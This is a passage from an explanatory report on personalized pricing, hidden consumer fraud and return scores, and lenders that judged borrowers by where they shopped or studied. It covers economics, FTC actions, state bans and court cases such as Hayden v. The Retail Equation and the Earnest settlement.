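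Economists call the difference between the most a customer would pay and what they do pay *consumer surplus*. Personalized pricing reduces it to zero in both rows of the table, since even when Carl gets his headphones for $60, he pays all that they are worth to him. Real shops have to guess his limit and might charge him $55 to be safe, which would leave him $5 better off. Customers benefit from the seller's uncertainty, so better data can hurt them. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the limited research, finding that some consumers gain and others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the practice becomes more sophisticated.

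The FTC cites Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), one of the few studies to test personalized prices on real customers. Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, which charges employers to advertise jobs. The site showed new business customers randomly chosen monthly prices between $19 and $399. The researchers used the information each firm gave when registering to estimate how price would affect its decision to subscribe, then tested the resulting personalized prices on other customers.

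ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, which turned out to be far below the most profitable price. Dubé and Misra estimated that the best single price would raise profits by 55 percent, and that personalized prices would raise them another 19 percent. Compared with the best single price, personalized prices would leave more than 60 percent of customers better off, but total consumer surplus would fall because a minority would pay much more.

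Defenders of personalized pricing can fairly cite that 60 percent, but the customers were businesses, and a small firm paying less for job ads is not the same as a poor household paying less for food. The comparison is also with the best single price, which was well above $99, so a customer who had been paying $99 would not have felt better off.

A person willing to pay a high price is not necessarily rich. Ruth might accept $100 because she has no time to look elsewhere or no other shop nearby. Under personalized pricing, people with fewer alternatives pay more, and sometimes those people have less money. This weakens the argument that personalized pricing works like a progressive tax, in which the well-off pay more so that others can pay less.

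### Competition between sellers

The headphone shop had no rivals. Competition can reverse the result, because personalized prices let each shop offer special deals to the other's customers.

Suppose two shops sell similar headphones that cost them $40 a pair, and every customer will buy from one or the other. Some customers have no preference between the shops, while others would pay up to $20 extra to buy from their favorite, with preferences spread evenly in between. If each shop must set one price for everyone, the standard model of this situation predicts that both will charge $60. Neither cuts its price further, because a cut to attract the other shop's customers would also lower the price for its own customers, who would have bought anyway.

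With personalized pricing, each shop can cut its price only for customers who prefer its rival, and it will go as low as $40 to win them. A customer who prefers the first shop by $12 can get the headphones from the second for $40, so the first can charge her no more than $52. Prices now range from $40 to $60 and average $50. No customer pays more than before, and both shops would be better off if neither had the data.

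Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou studied a much more general version of this problem in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024). They found that the outcome depends on how many consumers buy at all. If nearly everyone does, as in the example, personalized pricing tends to lower profits and help consumers. If many people buy nothing, each seller competes mainly against the customer's option of not buying, and the result is more like the single shop's. They also found that consumers can be worst off when only some companies can personalize prices, a result the FTC emphasizes.

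That last finding weakens the argument that competition will protect shoppers, because a large retailer with a loyalty program and years of purchase records knows much more about its customers than a small shop does. Groceries also only partly fit the case in which competition helps. Everyone buys food, but a family with one supermarket nearby and no car may have no other shop to switch to.

### Whether people consider it fair

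*Open to Exploitation* (2005), by Turow and two colleagues, reported a national survey of adults who had recently used the internet. Of those surveyed, 64 percent did not know that an online store could legally charge different people different prices at the same time of day, and 87 percent disagreed that it would be OK for a store they used to do so. The survey is more than twenty years old, and people have since had plenty of experience with changing airfares and ride prices.

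People seem to object to the use of information about them as individuals. Anna Priester and colleagues' *A Special Price Just for You* (2020), which the FTC quotes, found that people judged prices based on personal information less fair than prices set for broader segments. Saunders thinks scarcity matters too. He told Marketplace that shoppers tolerate changing prices for flights and rides because seats and cars are limited, but are much less likely to tolerate them in shops, where goods are plentiful.

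Disapproval does not prove harm. People might object less if they knew they were among the 60 percent who would save money, or if they were used to the practice. But their expectations matter legally, because the FTC's power over personalized pricing depends largely on whether the pricing misleads people.

### State and city laws

New York was the first state to pass a law on the subject. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires many businesses to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative complains that the notice omits which data the business used and whether the price went up or down, and it isn't clear what shoppers could do about it.

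Other governments have banned the practice. Maryland and Connecticut passed bans in the first half of 2026. New Jersey followed on July 23 with a ban that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) called one of the strongest in the country. According to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026), the state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels. These labels let a shop change prices quickly, but they show every customer the same price at any given moment, so the moratorium targets dynamic pricing more than personalized pricing. Seattle adopted a ban in October.

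New York lawmakers voted on June 4 to replace the state's notice requirement with a ban on prices based on personal data. Godoy (2026) reports in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* that the One Fair Price Act would prohibit prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as income, browsing history and real-time location. Companies would also have to disclose when they use dynamic pricing. New York City's council passed a separate ban on November 12 by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

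As of early December 2026, neither New York bill appears to have been signed. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the state bill, and Smalley reports that supporters worry she will weaken it even if she signs it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the city bill when it passed. Under the city's charter, it becomes law without his signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days of receiving it, and the council passed it by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

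### The FTC's proposal and inquiry

The FTC says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright. On August 19, 2026, it proposed to use its general power against unfair or deceptive practices instead. Under the proposal, where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalizes prices should clearly disclose that it does so, the basis for the personalization, and the types of data it used. Labeling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC compares this disclosure to the adverse action notices that lenders must send, which help people find and correct mistakes.

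The proposal gives seven examples of pricing that would raise legal concerns if the business did not disclose it:

- a food delivery company charges more because data suggest that a customer is unlikely or unable to leave home;
- a grocery chain charges more for milk because several children live in the household;
- a hotel charges more because a guest seems to be traveling to a funeral;
- a ride-hailing company charges more because the user has no competing app installed;
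- a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because the passenger may have a life-threatening condition;
- a retailer charges a recent crime victim more for home-security cameras;
- a retailer's website charges more because the shopper is already in its store or parking lot.

All seven examples involve customers who need the product badly or can't easily go elsewhere, and none depends on a customer being rich. They are all hypothetical, although the last resembles a real dispute. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who accused it of showing shoppers different prices depending on whether they were in its stores or its parking lots.

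The proposal requires disclosure only where people reasonably expect uniform prices, which could weaken it over time. If personalized pricing became common enough for shoppers to expect it everywhere, businesses could argue that failing to disclose it no longer misled anyone. The FTC also declined to say whether a fully disclosed practice could still be unfair, so it left open whether the hotel could charge the mourner more after telling her why. The comment period ended on November 21, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version, which would not bind businesses or courts in any case.

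On October 28 the FTC also began asking companies directly about their prices, as Ferguson thought it should have done in the earlier study. The nine companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). They have 45 days from receiving the order to describe the data and tools they use, so their answers are due around mid-December. The inquiry also covers whether ride-hailing and delivery companies set workers' pay from personal data, such as a driver's record of accepting jobs. It is a market study and does not accuse any of the nine of breaking the law.

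Several of them deny personalizing prices at all. Delta told Durbin that it had never used, tested or planned a fare that targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data. Walmart's chief executive said the company does not and will not set prices from shoppers' income, purchase history or willingness to pay. Target's denial is narrower. The company said it doesn't use personal information to *raise* prices based on who customers are, where they live or when they shop, which would still allow it to lower prices for some of them.

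### Disclosure or prohibition

Disclosing personalized prices keeps their possible benefits. If the headphone shop tells Ruth that her $100 price reflects her past purchases, she can open a private browser window or buy elsewhere, while Carl still pays $60. Notices would also give researchers and regulators a list of companies to investigate. But a notice helps only people who have time to act on it. A passenger on the way to the emergency room doesn't have that time, and the shop may be charging Ruth more because she doesn't either.

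A ban protects people who can't shop around, but it may remove low prices along with high ones. In the first row of the example with Ruth and Carl, a ban would leave Carl without headphones and save Ruth nothing. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting discounts. New York State's bill would allow loyalty programs and discounts for groups such as seniors and teachers, and New York City's bill would allow "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent".

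The exemptions could allow personalized pricing to continue. Suppose the shop raises its list price from $80 to $100, then sends a $20 "member reward" to customers who seem likely to leave. Ruth pays $100 and Carl pays $80, as they would under openly personalized prices. If the reward goes to every member, Ruth can join and pay $80 too. If the shop's software chooses who receives it, the ban has achieved very little. A sensible test for an exemption is therefore whether anyone who meets a published condition can get the discount. Loyalty programs need particular care because they also collect the purchase records that a shop would use to personalize its offers.

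Opponents of bans can also point out that lawmakers are acting on thin evidence. The leading field experiment found that most customers would gain from personalized prices compared with the best single price, and competition may lower prices further. The best-known study of grocery prices found price tests that appeared to be random. A ban is also hard to enforce because shoppers rarely see each other's prices, and an agency would need the seller's internal records to prove how those prices were set.

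A disclosure rule is just as hard to enforce as a ban, because a company that hides its use of personal data can also leave out the notice. A ban would sacrifice benefits only where companies personalize prices. If Delta and Walmart are telling the truth, they and their customers would lose almost nothing from a ban today.

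## Hidden trust scores for shoppers and guests

A business can refuse to deal with a customer instead of charging them more. Many companies hire a vendor whose software predicts how likely an order, return or booking is to involve cheating. The prediction is called a *fraud score* or *trust score*, and customers seldom know it exists.

### How one error can follow a customer

A typical system works in four steps:

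1. The business sends the vendor details of the transaction, such as the address and the device in use.
2. The vendor looks for links to earlier activity, often at other businesses that hire it.
3. A model compares the transaction with past cases of fraud and produces a score.
4. The business accepts the transaction, holds it for a check, or refuses it.

Because fraud is rare, a shop using even a good fraud model can turn away more honest customers than thieves. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 orders are fraudulent. The model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 honest orders, or 198. The shop refuses 288 orders, more than two-thirds of them from honest customers. If each fraud costs the shop $100 and each honest order earns it $20, the shop is still better off with the model, because it avoids $9,000 in losses and gives up $3,960 in profit.

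The shop's calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the customer, which can be much greater when many businesses use the same vendor. Suppose Carl buys a used phone whose last owner ordered takeout with stolen cards. A vendor that recognizes the phone might flag Carl at every shop it serves. Even if the vendor kept each client's records separate, Carl could get the same wrong score everywhere, because the same model would compare him with the same kind of fraudster. Each shop loses only $20 by refusing him, so none has much reason to investigate.

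A *reputation score* follows a person from one company to another and is used as a proxy for their trustworthiness. The three systems below fit this definition to different degrees.

### One reporter's file at Sift

In 2019 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill obtained her file from Sift, which Airbnb, Yelp and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had hired to spot stolen cards and identity thieves. Her story, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *I got access to my secret consumer score. Now you can, too*, describes a file of more than 400 pages. The file included every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of Yelp delivery orders and a log of each time she had opened the Coinbase app. Sift had recorded a chicken tikka masala she ordered three years earlier and her complaint about ants in a holiday rental. Many entries carried a percentage for labels such as "fraud" or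 "account takeover", but the file had no overall score.

Jason Tan, Sift's chief executive, told Hill that the company did not sell or share the data and predicted only "risks for particular events at particular times". A Sift spokesperson had earlier described the score as "like a credit score, but for overall trustworthiness", according to *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019), a petition by the consumer group #REPRESENT. According to the petition, the score runs from 1 to 100 and is based on more than 16,000 pieces of information.

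Tan's description is more modest, but it still allows one company's error to affect a customer at another. He said that if someone uses a device to place a Yelp order with a stolen card, Sift can flag that device when it appears on Airbnb. According to the petition, Sift has similarly said that a customer flagged at Instacart might have trouble buying from the furniture retailer Wayfair. Sharing these flags helps stop a thief who moves from site to site, but it would be just as effective against Carl.

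Sift had begun giving people their files in June 2019, and Tan said few had asked. Kustomer, which sells customer-service software, promised Hill a report within days but never sent it. A HuffPost reporter who tried to follow Hill's instructions that November wrote that the attempt had so far failed.

### How The Retail Equation scores returns

The Retail Equation, part of the software company Appriss Retail, advises stores on whether to accept a return. The petition says that its clients included Best Buy, Home Depot and Sephora, and that 34,000 American stores used it. When a customer asks for a refund, the software links the request to the person's earlier purchases and returns, for example through a driver's license number. It then recommends that the store approve the return, warn the customer or deny the request.

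The Retail Equation's *Was your return denied?* lists the factors that the software may consider: how often the customer returns things, what those things are worth, whether there is a receipt, and what the customer has bought. In a leaflet for shoppers, The Retail Equation (2022) says that about 1 percent of consumers get a warning or denial. The company used to tell refused customers that they had not necessarily done anything wrong. It judged them by resemblance, and the petition quotes its explanation that a refused customer's history is "similar to patterns often associated with such behavior", meaning fraud or abuse.

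The Retail Equation says it considers a customer's history only at the retailer handling the return and that retailer's affiliated brands. A mistake at Home Depot should not affect a return at Sephora, so this score is less of a reputation score than Sift's.

Mistakes are hard to fix even at a single store. A refused customer can ask for a Retail Activity Report, which lists the transactions behind the decision. If the report is wrong, The Retail Equation passes the complaint to the retailer and says it cannot override a denial itself. In an unverified complaint to the Better Business Bureau, one shopper wrote that a store manager said he could not override The Retail Equation. According to the complaint, the shopper learned by phone of a one-year ban on returns at that store, and the report that followed listed only the return the store had just refused, which left the shopper nothing to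 dispute.

### What Airbnb's patent described

Airbnb once told users that it scores every reservation for risk before confirming it. *Airbnb Gives Renters Secret Risk Assessments And Personality Tests*, a post on a forum for hosts, quotes the company as saying it evaluates "hundreds of signals" to flag suspicious activity, but the quoted passage does not name any of them.

*In re Airbnb*, by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes a patent that Airbnb acquired when it bought the start-up Trooly. The patented software would search websites, databases and social media for signs that a person had used a false profile, committed a crime, done sex work, taken part in a civil lawsuit or written something with "negative language". It would also rate people for traits such as neuroticism, narcissism and psychopathy, and adjust their scores based on the scores of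 people they know.

Some of these signs, such as a record of fraud, are obviously relevant to the safety of a host's home. Others, such as involvement in a civil lawsuit, are poor proxies. Suing a landlord over a broken boiler, for example, does not suggest that a tenant will damage an apartment. But companies patent many things they never use, and EPIC's summary does not show which parts of the patent Airbnb put into practice.

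In August 2022 Airbnb announced software to block guests who seemed likely to throw a party. Parties damage homes and annoy neighbors, so hosts have good reason to want such a filter. EPIC (2022) objected that Airbnb had not disclosed the system's logic or shown that it was accurate. A blocked guest would also struggle to contest the decision, because he cannot prove that he would not have thrown a party.

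### Two complaints to the FTC

#REPRESENT, a project of the Consumer Education Foundation in California, wrote the petition that quotes Sift's spokesperson. In June 2019 the group asked the FTC to investigate secret scores used for prices, customer service, fraud checks, housing and jobs, and to prohibit any that broke the law against unfair or deceptive practices. It did not ask the agency to limit data collection, an effort it believed had already failed.

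Its best evidence is what the vendors had said about their own products, and some of its other claims are weaker. The petition suggests that data brokers know enough to predict every consumer's behavior almost perfectly, but brokers in the tests by Neumann and colleagues often got people's gender wrong. #REPRESENT also compared the prices it saw on Home Depot's website with those shown to an anonymous server elsewhere, and its own prices were higher for 6 of 24 paint products. The shopper's location could explain that difference without any secret score.

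In its February 2020 complaint about Airbnb, EPIC argued that the scores were unfair because guests could not understand or meaningfully challenge them, and that Airbnb had not established their accuracy. It also argued that Airbnb was a consumer reporting agency, because the scores assessed people's "character" and "general reputation". That argument is incomplete, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act probably does not cover scores that a company keeps for its own use, and EPIC's summary does not say whether anyone outside Airbnb received them.

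As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced any action in response to the petition or the complaint.

### Whether a returns score is a consumer report

The courts have given shoppers more of an answer. In July 2020, shoppers sued The Retail Equation in California, and the case came to include seven retailers, among them Sephora, Home Depot and CVS. Their main federal claim depended on whether a returns score is a *consumer report*. If it is, The Retail Equation must follow reasonable procedures to keep it accurate, show people their files and reinvestigate disputed entries. A store that refuses a return because of the score may then have to send an adverse action notice.

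Under the Act's eligibility test, the answer depended on whether the score helped decide if a consumer could get credit, insurance, employment or something else on the Act's list.

In May 2022, Judge David Carter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled for The Retail Equation in *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*. He reasoned that credit means a right to pay later, and a person returning a sweater has already paid. The shoppers replied that they were extending credit to the store, since it owed them a refund. Carter answered that the Act covers decisions about the consumer's eligibility for credit, not the store's. The Retail Equation's contract with one retailer called it a "consumer reporting agency", but that did not change the outcome.

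The ruling follows the Act's definition of credit closely but contains little about the Act's other permitted purposes. One of these is a business's legitimate need for information in a transaction that the consumer initiates. A return looks like such a transaction, but the ruling does not address whether it counts.

Carter also dismissed the claims under California's privacy law because the provision that lets individuals sue covers disclosures caused by poor security, and the stores had shared the data on purpose. He let a claim for invasion of privacy continue. The shoppers alleged that The Retail Equation scored people partly on data about their relatives, their social networks and whoever else was in the store at the time. The company does not mention such data in its public account of its software. A judge must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not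 establish that they are. Law360's *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*, a timeline of the case, lists nothing after this ruling.

A second group of shoppers sued in Pennsylvania in 2021. According to Law360's *Hannum et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*, a judge sent the claims against Best Buy and Dick's Sporting Goods to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, in September 2022. The judge also dismissed out-of-state shoppers' claims against other retailers, leaving those shoppers to sue elsewhere. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the scores were accurate.

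A newer case avoids the obstacle that defeated the returns claim. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software gives job applicants a "Match Score". Employment is on the Act's list, so the applicants do not have to argue that they were asking for credit. A win for them would help other scored job applicants, but not necessarily shoppers who return purchases.

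### What fraud costs retailers

Companies defend the scores by pointing to their losses. Appriss Retail (2026) estimates that Americans returned $706 billion of merchandise in 2025 and that fraud and abuse accounted for $100 billion of it. The Retail Equation argues that if stores can stop the few customers who exploit return policies, they can keep those policies generous for everyone else. The argument is reasonable, since a store without such software might shorten its return period for all customers.

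Appriss Retail attributes $86 billion of the $100 billion to abuse rather than fraud. Russell (2026), in *Study*, defines abuse as "excessive but legitimate returns". Fraud, such as returning stolen goods, makes up only about 2 percent of returned merchandise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a National Retail Federation finding that 9 percent of returns are fraudulent, so the industry's estimates differ widely. The totals also seem to count the full value of the goods, although a store can often resell an unworn shirt.

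Stores have less incentive to avoid mistakes with returns than with orders, because a store that wrongly refuses an order loses a sale, while one that wrongly refuses a return keeps the money. In a sales leaflet, Appriss Retail claims that its software reduces the value of returns by 8.2 percent and that "reduced returns equal increased net sales". By that measure, refusing an honest return counts as a success. The main check on stores is that customers may leave. In Appriss Retail's *2024 Consumer Returns Report* (2024), 31 percent of consumers said they had stopped shopping at certain retailers after a bad experience with a return.

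### Secrecy and the right to correct a file

Vendors also have a good reason to keep some of their methods secret. If thieves knew that paying for fast shipping raised their scores, they would choose slow shipping. Fraud methods keep changing too. TechRadar's *AI image tools*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that image generators are fueling retail fraud.

This justifies hiding how much each signal counts, but not the facts in a person's file. If Carl could see that his phone was linked to someone else's stolen cards, he could show when he bought the phone, and a thief would learn nothing about the model. A vendor would have to verify who was asking, since a file like Hill's would be useful to an identity thief. Companies already do this by requesting a photo of a driver's license.

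Secrecy makes even less sense for abuse, because the store wants those customers to change their behavior. The Retail Equation already publishes its factors and advises people to make fewer returns. Appriss Retail reports that 90 percent of consumers will buy again after a warning, which suggests that stores could warn people before refusing their returns and lose few customers. Its survey also found that 80 percent of consumers want transparency about how AI makes decisions on returns.

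The vendors' tools are becoming more comprehensive. Appriss Retail said in 2026 that it covered 40 percent of all US transactions. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Appriss Retail launches dashboard for returns data* that the company launched a dashboard that October that lets a retailer examine a customer's profile "across transactions, channels and identities". Linking identities helps a store catch someone who returns stolen goods under several names. It could also merge the records of two honest people who share an address, much as a data broker might confuse Jane Doe with Jane Dae.

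Shoppers' rights have not kept up with this scoring. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *List of consumer reporting companies* (2025) includes companies that track returns and is meant to help people request their files. But the bureau says a company's presence on the list does not determine whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to it. In August 2025, the bureau also proposed supervising only consumer reporting companies with more than $41 million in annual receipts from that business, up from $7 million, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

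Shoppers can still ask for a report, as *Stores keep a file on your returns* (Komando, 2026) advises. Californians have a legal right to see the data that many companies hold on them. Elsewhere in the United States, access often depends on the vendor's policy. Under the California ruling, a shopper who finds a mistake in a returns file cannot use the Fair Credit Reporting Act to make The Retail Equation investigate it.

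## US lenders that judged people by where they shopped or studied

US law gives borrowers more protection from scoring than it gives shoppers who return goods. A lender that refuses someone credit or worsens their terms must generally explain why. In 2008, a lender told a cardholder in one such explanation that it was counting other people's debts against him. Student lenders later used the records of applicants' colleges in a similar way.

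### A credit limit cut because of other shoppers

Kevin Johnson left for his honeymoon in Jamaica in October 2008. According to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers*, he came home to a letter in which American Express lowered his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One reason the company gave was that other customers of places "where you recently shopped have a poor repayment history with American Express."

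Johnson told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had a high credit score and a perfect payment record with the company. In ABC7 News' *American Express considers some stores "risky"*, he said he hadn't known companies could judge his creditworthiness "based on others around you".

The company's reason could be true and still be weak evidence of whether Johnson would default. Suppose 3 percent of all cardholders default, but 6 percent of those who shop at a certain discount store do. The store's customers are twice as likely to default as the average cardholder, but 94 percent of them repay.

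The store matters even less once the lender considers a customer's own payment record. Suppose most of the store's defaulters had missed payments before. Among people who have always paid on time, the default rate might be 1.1 percent for the store's customers and 1 percent for everyone else. If Carl has always paid on time, he is only slightly riskier than someone with the same record who shops elsewhere. A lender that cuts his limit because of the 6 percent figure is counting other people's missed payments against him. A Finnish tribunal later objected to a loan refusal on similar grounds.

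American Express changed its account of the practice several times. After the television program *Good Morning America* covered the story, a spokeswoman told the program that the company was "no longer using customer shopping patterns in our model". Its staff were to tell customers that where they shopped had never been the only reason for a cut. Later, according to Consumerist's *AmEx Denies Existence Of A Store Blacklist*, the company denied ever blacklisting people for shopping at particular stores and withdrew its earlier statement that shopping patterns had contributed to the cuts. That denial is hard to reconcile with the letters it had sent.

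### CompuCredit's hidden list of purchases

CompuCredit marketed credit cards to people with poor credit, including one that offered "up to $3,250" in credit. The FTC's *Subprime Credit Card Marketer to Provide at Least $114 Million* (2008) describes how the company withheld half of that credit for the first 90 days, monitored customers' purchases during that time without telling them, and might lower their limits based on an undisclosed "behavioral" scoring model.

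Consumerist's *Use Your Credit Card At A Marriage Counselor* lists some of the places where using a card could trigger a cut: tire and retreading shops, massage parlors, bars, billiard halls and marriage counselors. Marriage counseling presumably counted because couples who divorce often struggle with money. But the model would penalize a couple for seeking help and miss an equally unhappy couple who didn't or who paid in cash.

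CompuCredit's general counsel defended the practice to BusinessWeek, in remarks quoted by the blog Hitched (2008). He argued that the company makes a new decision to lend each time a customer uses a card, and that such models were "commonplace across the industry". His first point is accurate, because a card issuer, unlike a mortgage lender, keeps lending and so has good reason to keep reviewing accounts. But that does not justify hiding from customers what might lower their limits.

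The FTC sued CompuCredit in June 2008, and the company settled that December for at least $114 million in redress. Most of the redress came as credits to customers' card accounts, according to insideARM's *CompuCredit and Its Collection Agency*. *FDIC Announces $114 million Compucredit Settlement* reports that the company also agreed to pay a $2.4 million penalty to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator.

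These sums are a poor measure of the harm from scoring people by their purchases, because the FTC also accused CompuCredit of hiding fees that left some customers with only $115 of available credit, and its collection agency of calling people more than 20 times a day. The FTC's complaint about the scoring model was that CompuCredit had failed to disclose it, so the case didn't establish that it is illegal for a lender to judge people by their purchases.

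### How common the practice was

In 2009, Congress asked the Federal Reserve to find out how many card issuers did this. For its 2010 *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*, the Federal Reserve surveyed 175 issuers, including the 100 largest. It made the survey mandatory so that issuers with something to hide could not skip it.

Only six issuers had cut limits in the previous three years because of where people shopped, what kinds of purchases they made or who held their mortgages. But five of the six were among the 25 largest issuers, and together the six had about 74 million active accounts, roughly a fifth of the total in the survey. CompuCredit's lawyer was therefore wrong if he meant that most issuers scored people by their purchases, though scoring them by how they repay was common.

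The table covers the 25 months to November 2009. Some cardholders appear in more than one row.

| What issuers considered | Cardholders it could have affected | Cardholders whose limits were cut at least partly for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of purchase | 60.4 million | 124,485 |
| Mortgage lender | 13.8 million | 107,777 |
| Particular merchant | 13.8 million | 90,388 |
| Location of purchase | 5.2 million | 12,380 |
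| Any of these | | 323,714 |

Another 194,246 cardholders had their interest rates raised partly because of the types of purchases they made. By November 2009 the practice had become rare. Two issuers still used it, and it contributed to 1,890 of the roughly 340,000 limit cuts they made that month.

The Federal Reserve did not name the issuers, but one had used a method much like the one in Johnson's letter. It looked at how other cardholders who shopped at the same merchants had repaid. It compared people with similar credit characteristics, which partly separates the effect of the store from the effect of a customer's own record. Another issuer cut the limits of customers with low credit scores who had not shopped at its affiliated store, because it had found that they fell behind more often.

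These counts probably understate how much shopping mattered. The survey counted a cardholder only if the issuer's adverse action notice gave one of these practices as a reason, and such notices list at most four main reasons. A factor that slightly lowered millions of scores might never be listed. The survey also left out charge cards, whose users must pay the full balance each month.

Staff could not tell whether the practice hurt minority customers more than others. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars card issuers from collecting data on their customers' race. The rule makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also makes the effects of a neutral-looking score harder to check.

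The staff did have a separate sample of credit records that included race. From mid-2007 to the end of 2008, 11.1 percent of minority cardholders had a limit cut on at least one card, compared with 7.9 percent of white cardholders. But those figures include cuts for any reason and do not adjust for differences in credit risk. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, complained that the Federal Reserve could have done more to estimate the impact on minority and low-income customers.

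The Federal Reserve warned that a ban could prevent useful innovations, and that issuers need to know where customers shop to detect stolen cards. A law could allow the data for fraud checks and forbid it for setting limits, but the report also found that issuers were already losing interest. Several said bad publicity had put them off. Some of that publicity came from customers like Johnson, who could show reporters American Express's explanation because the law required the company to give one.

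### How a college's default rate enters a score

Student lenders have judged applicants by other people who borrowed to attend the same college. The US Department of Education publishes a *cohort default rate* for each college, which is the share of its borrowers starting to repay federal loans in a given year who default by the end of the second year after that. The department uses the rate to judge colleges, which can lose access to federal student aid if too many of their borrowers default.

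A lender can turn a college's default rate into points. Suppose Ruth and Carl each want to refinance $30,000 of student debt over five years. They have the same income and repayment record, but 2 percent of borrowers from Ruth's college defaulted, compared with 12 percent from Carl's.

| Part of the score | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 35 | 35 |
| Own repayment record | 40 | 40 |
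| College's default rate | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 80 |

If the lender charges 6 percent interest to people who score at least 90 and 8 percent to those who score between 75 and 89, Carl will pay about $1,700 more than Ruth over the life of the loan.

The rate represents people like Carl poorly. It includes dropouts, who default much more often than graduates, while people who refinance usually have a degree and a job. It can also act as a proxy for race, because Black students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates.

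### The Earnest settlement

Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest used the cohort default rate to score people refinancing their loans. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Disparate Impact Lives* that Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company on July 10, 2025. Her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denied.

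Campbell alleged that the default-rate points penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement does not give the size of the disparity, so outsiders cannot judge how much the variable mattered. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

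Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override the model's recommendations on approvals and prices, but their judgment was no safeguard. The company gave them five pages of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An employee could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model called for a higher rate. Staff discussed one another's biases in internal messages. According to Campbell, Earnest then designed the model for its new student loans at least partly to reproduce these earlier decisions. If so, the model would have reflected the staff's habits as well as whatever they knew about risk.

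Earnest's refusal letters could also mislead applicants about why they were refused, whereas Johnson's letter told him what had counted against him. Earnest's employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions left out educational factors that the model used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant refused because of her college might have received a letter giving a different reason, and tried to fix a problem she didn't have.

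The settlement requires Earnest to:

- stop using cohort default rates and school rankings in its models;
- end the automatic refusal of applicants without a green card;
- test its lending models every year for unequal effects;
- keep records of each model's data, settings and test results;
- give accurate and specific reasons when it refuses a loan;
- report to the attorney general on its compliance, with annual reports for three years after the first.

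Earnest had stopped using cohort default rates almost eight years before the settlement, so banning them changes little. The testing requirement is more useful, because some other variable could have the same effect.

### The case for considering education

Lenders mainly defend a variable like this by saying that it predicts repayment. If graduates of one college default less often than graduates of another with similar incomes and credit records, a lender that ignores the difference makes the safer group pay for the riskier group's defaults. Education data can also help people with a *thin credit file*, who have borrowed too little for a conventional score to assess them well. A lender can consider a recent graduate's degree, and perhaps a job, even if the graduate has never had a credit card.

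Upstart, a lending company founded in 2012, built its business on this argument. Its software uses education and employment along with conventional credit data. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results that Upstart had given it. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a conventional one, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower. Approvals increased for every racial and ethnic group tested.

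Those results support the claim that more data can widen access to credit. But they come from Upstart's own comparison, and they describe the whole model, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from education data or whether people from some colleges paid more than they should have.

For its February 2020 report *Educational Redlining*, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, asked Upstart for quotes on a $30,000, five-year loan for applicants who were identical except for where they had studied. The graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than the graduate of New York University. The graduate of New Mexico State University, where many students are Hispanic, would have paid at least $1,724 more than the New York University graduate.

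Because only the college changed, the test is good evidence that the college affected the price. But with so few colleges and one invented borrower, it can't show how Upstart treated Black or Hispanic customers in general. It also included no data on how graduates of these universities repaid their loans, so it can't show whether the price differences matched differences in risk.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

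That December, Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let an outside monitor examine its lending. The monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It could use information from Upstart to study the model and its results, whereas the Student Borrower Protection Center had seen only price quotes.

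Upstart did not record applicants' race, so the monitor estimated it from their names and addresses, much as Meta does for housing ads. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants substantially less often than white applicants. This is compatible with Upstart's own figures, because a model can approve more Black applicants than a conventional one would and still approve them at a much lower rate than white applicants.

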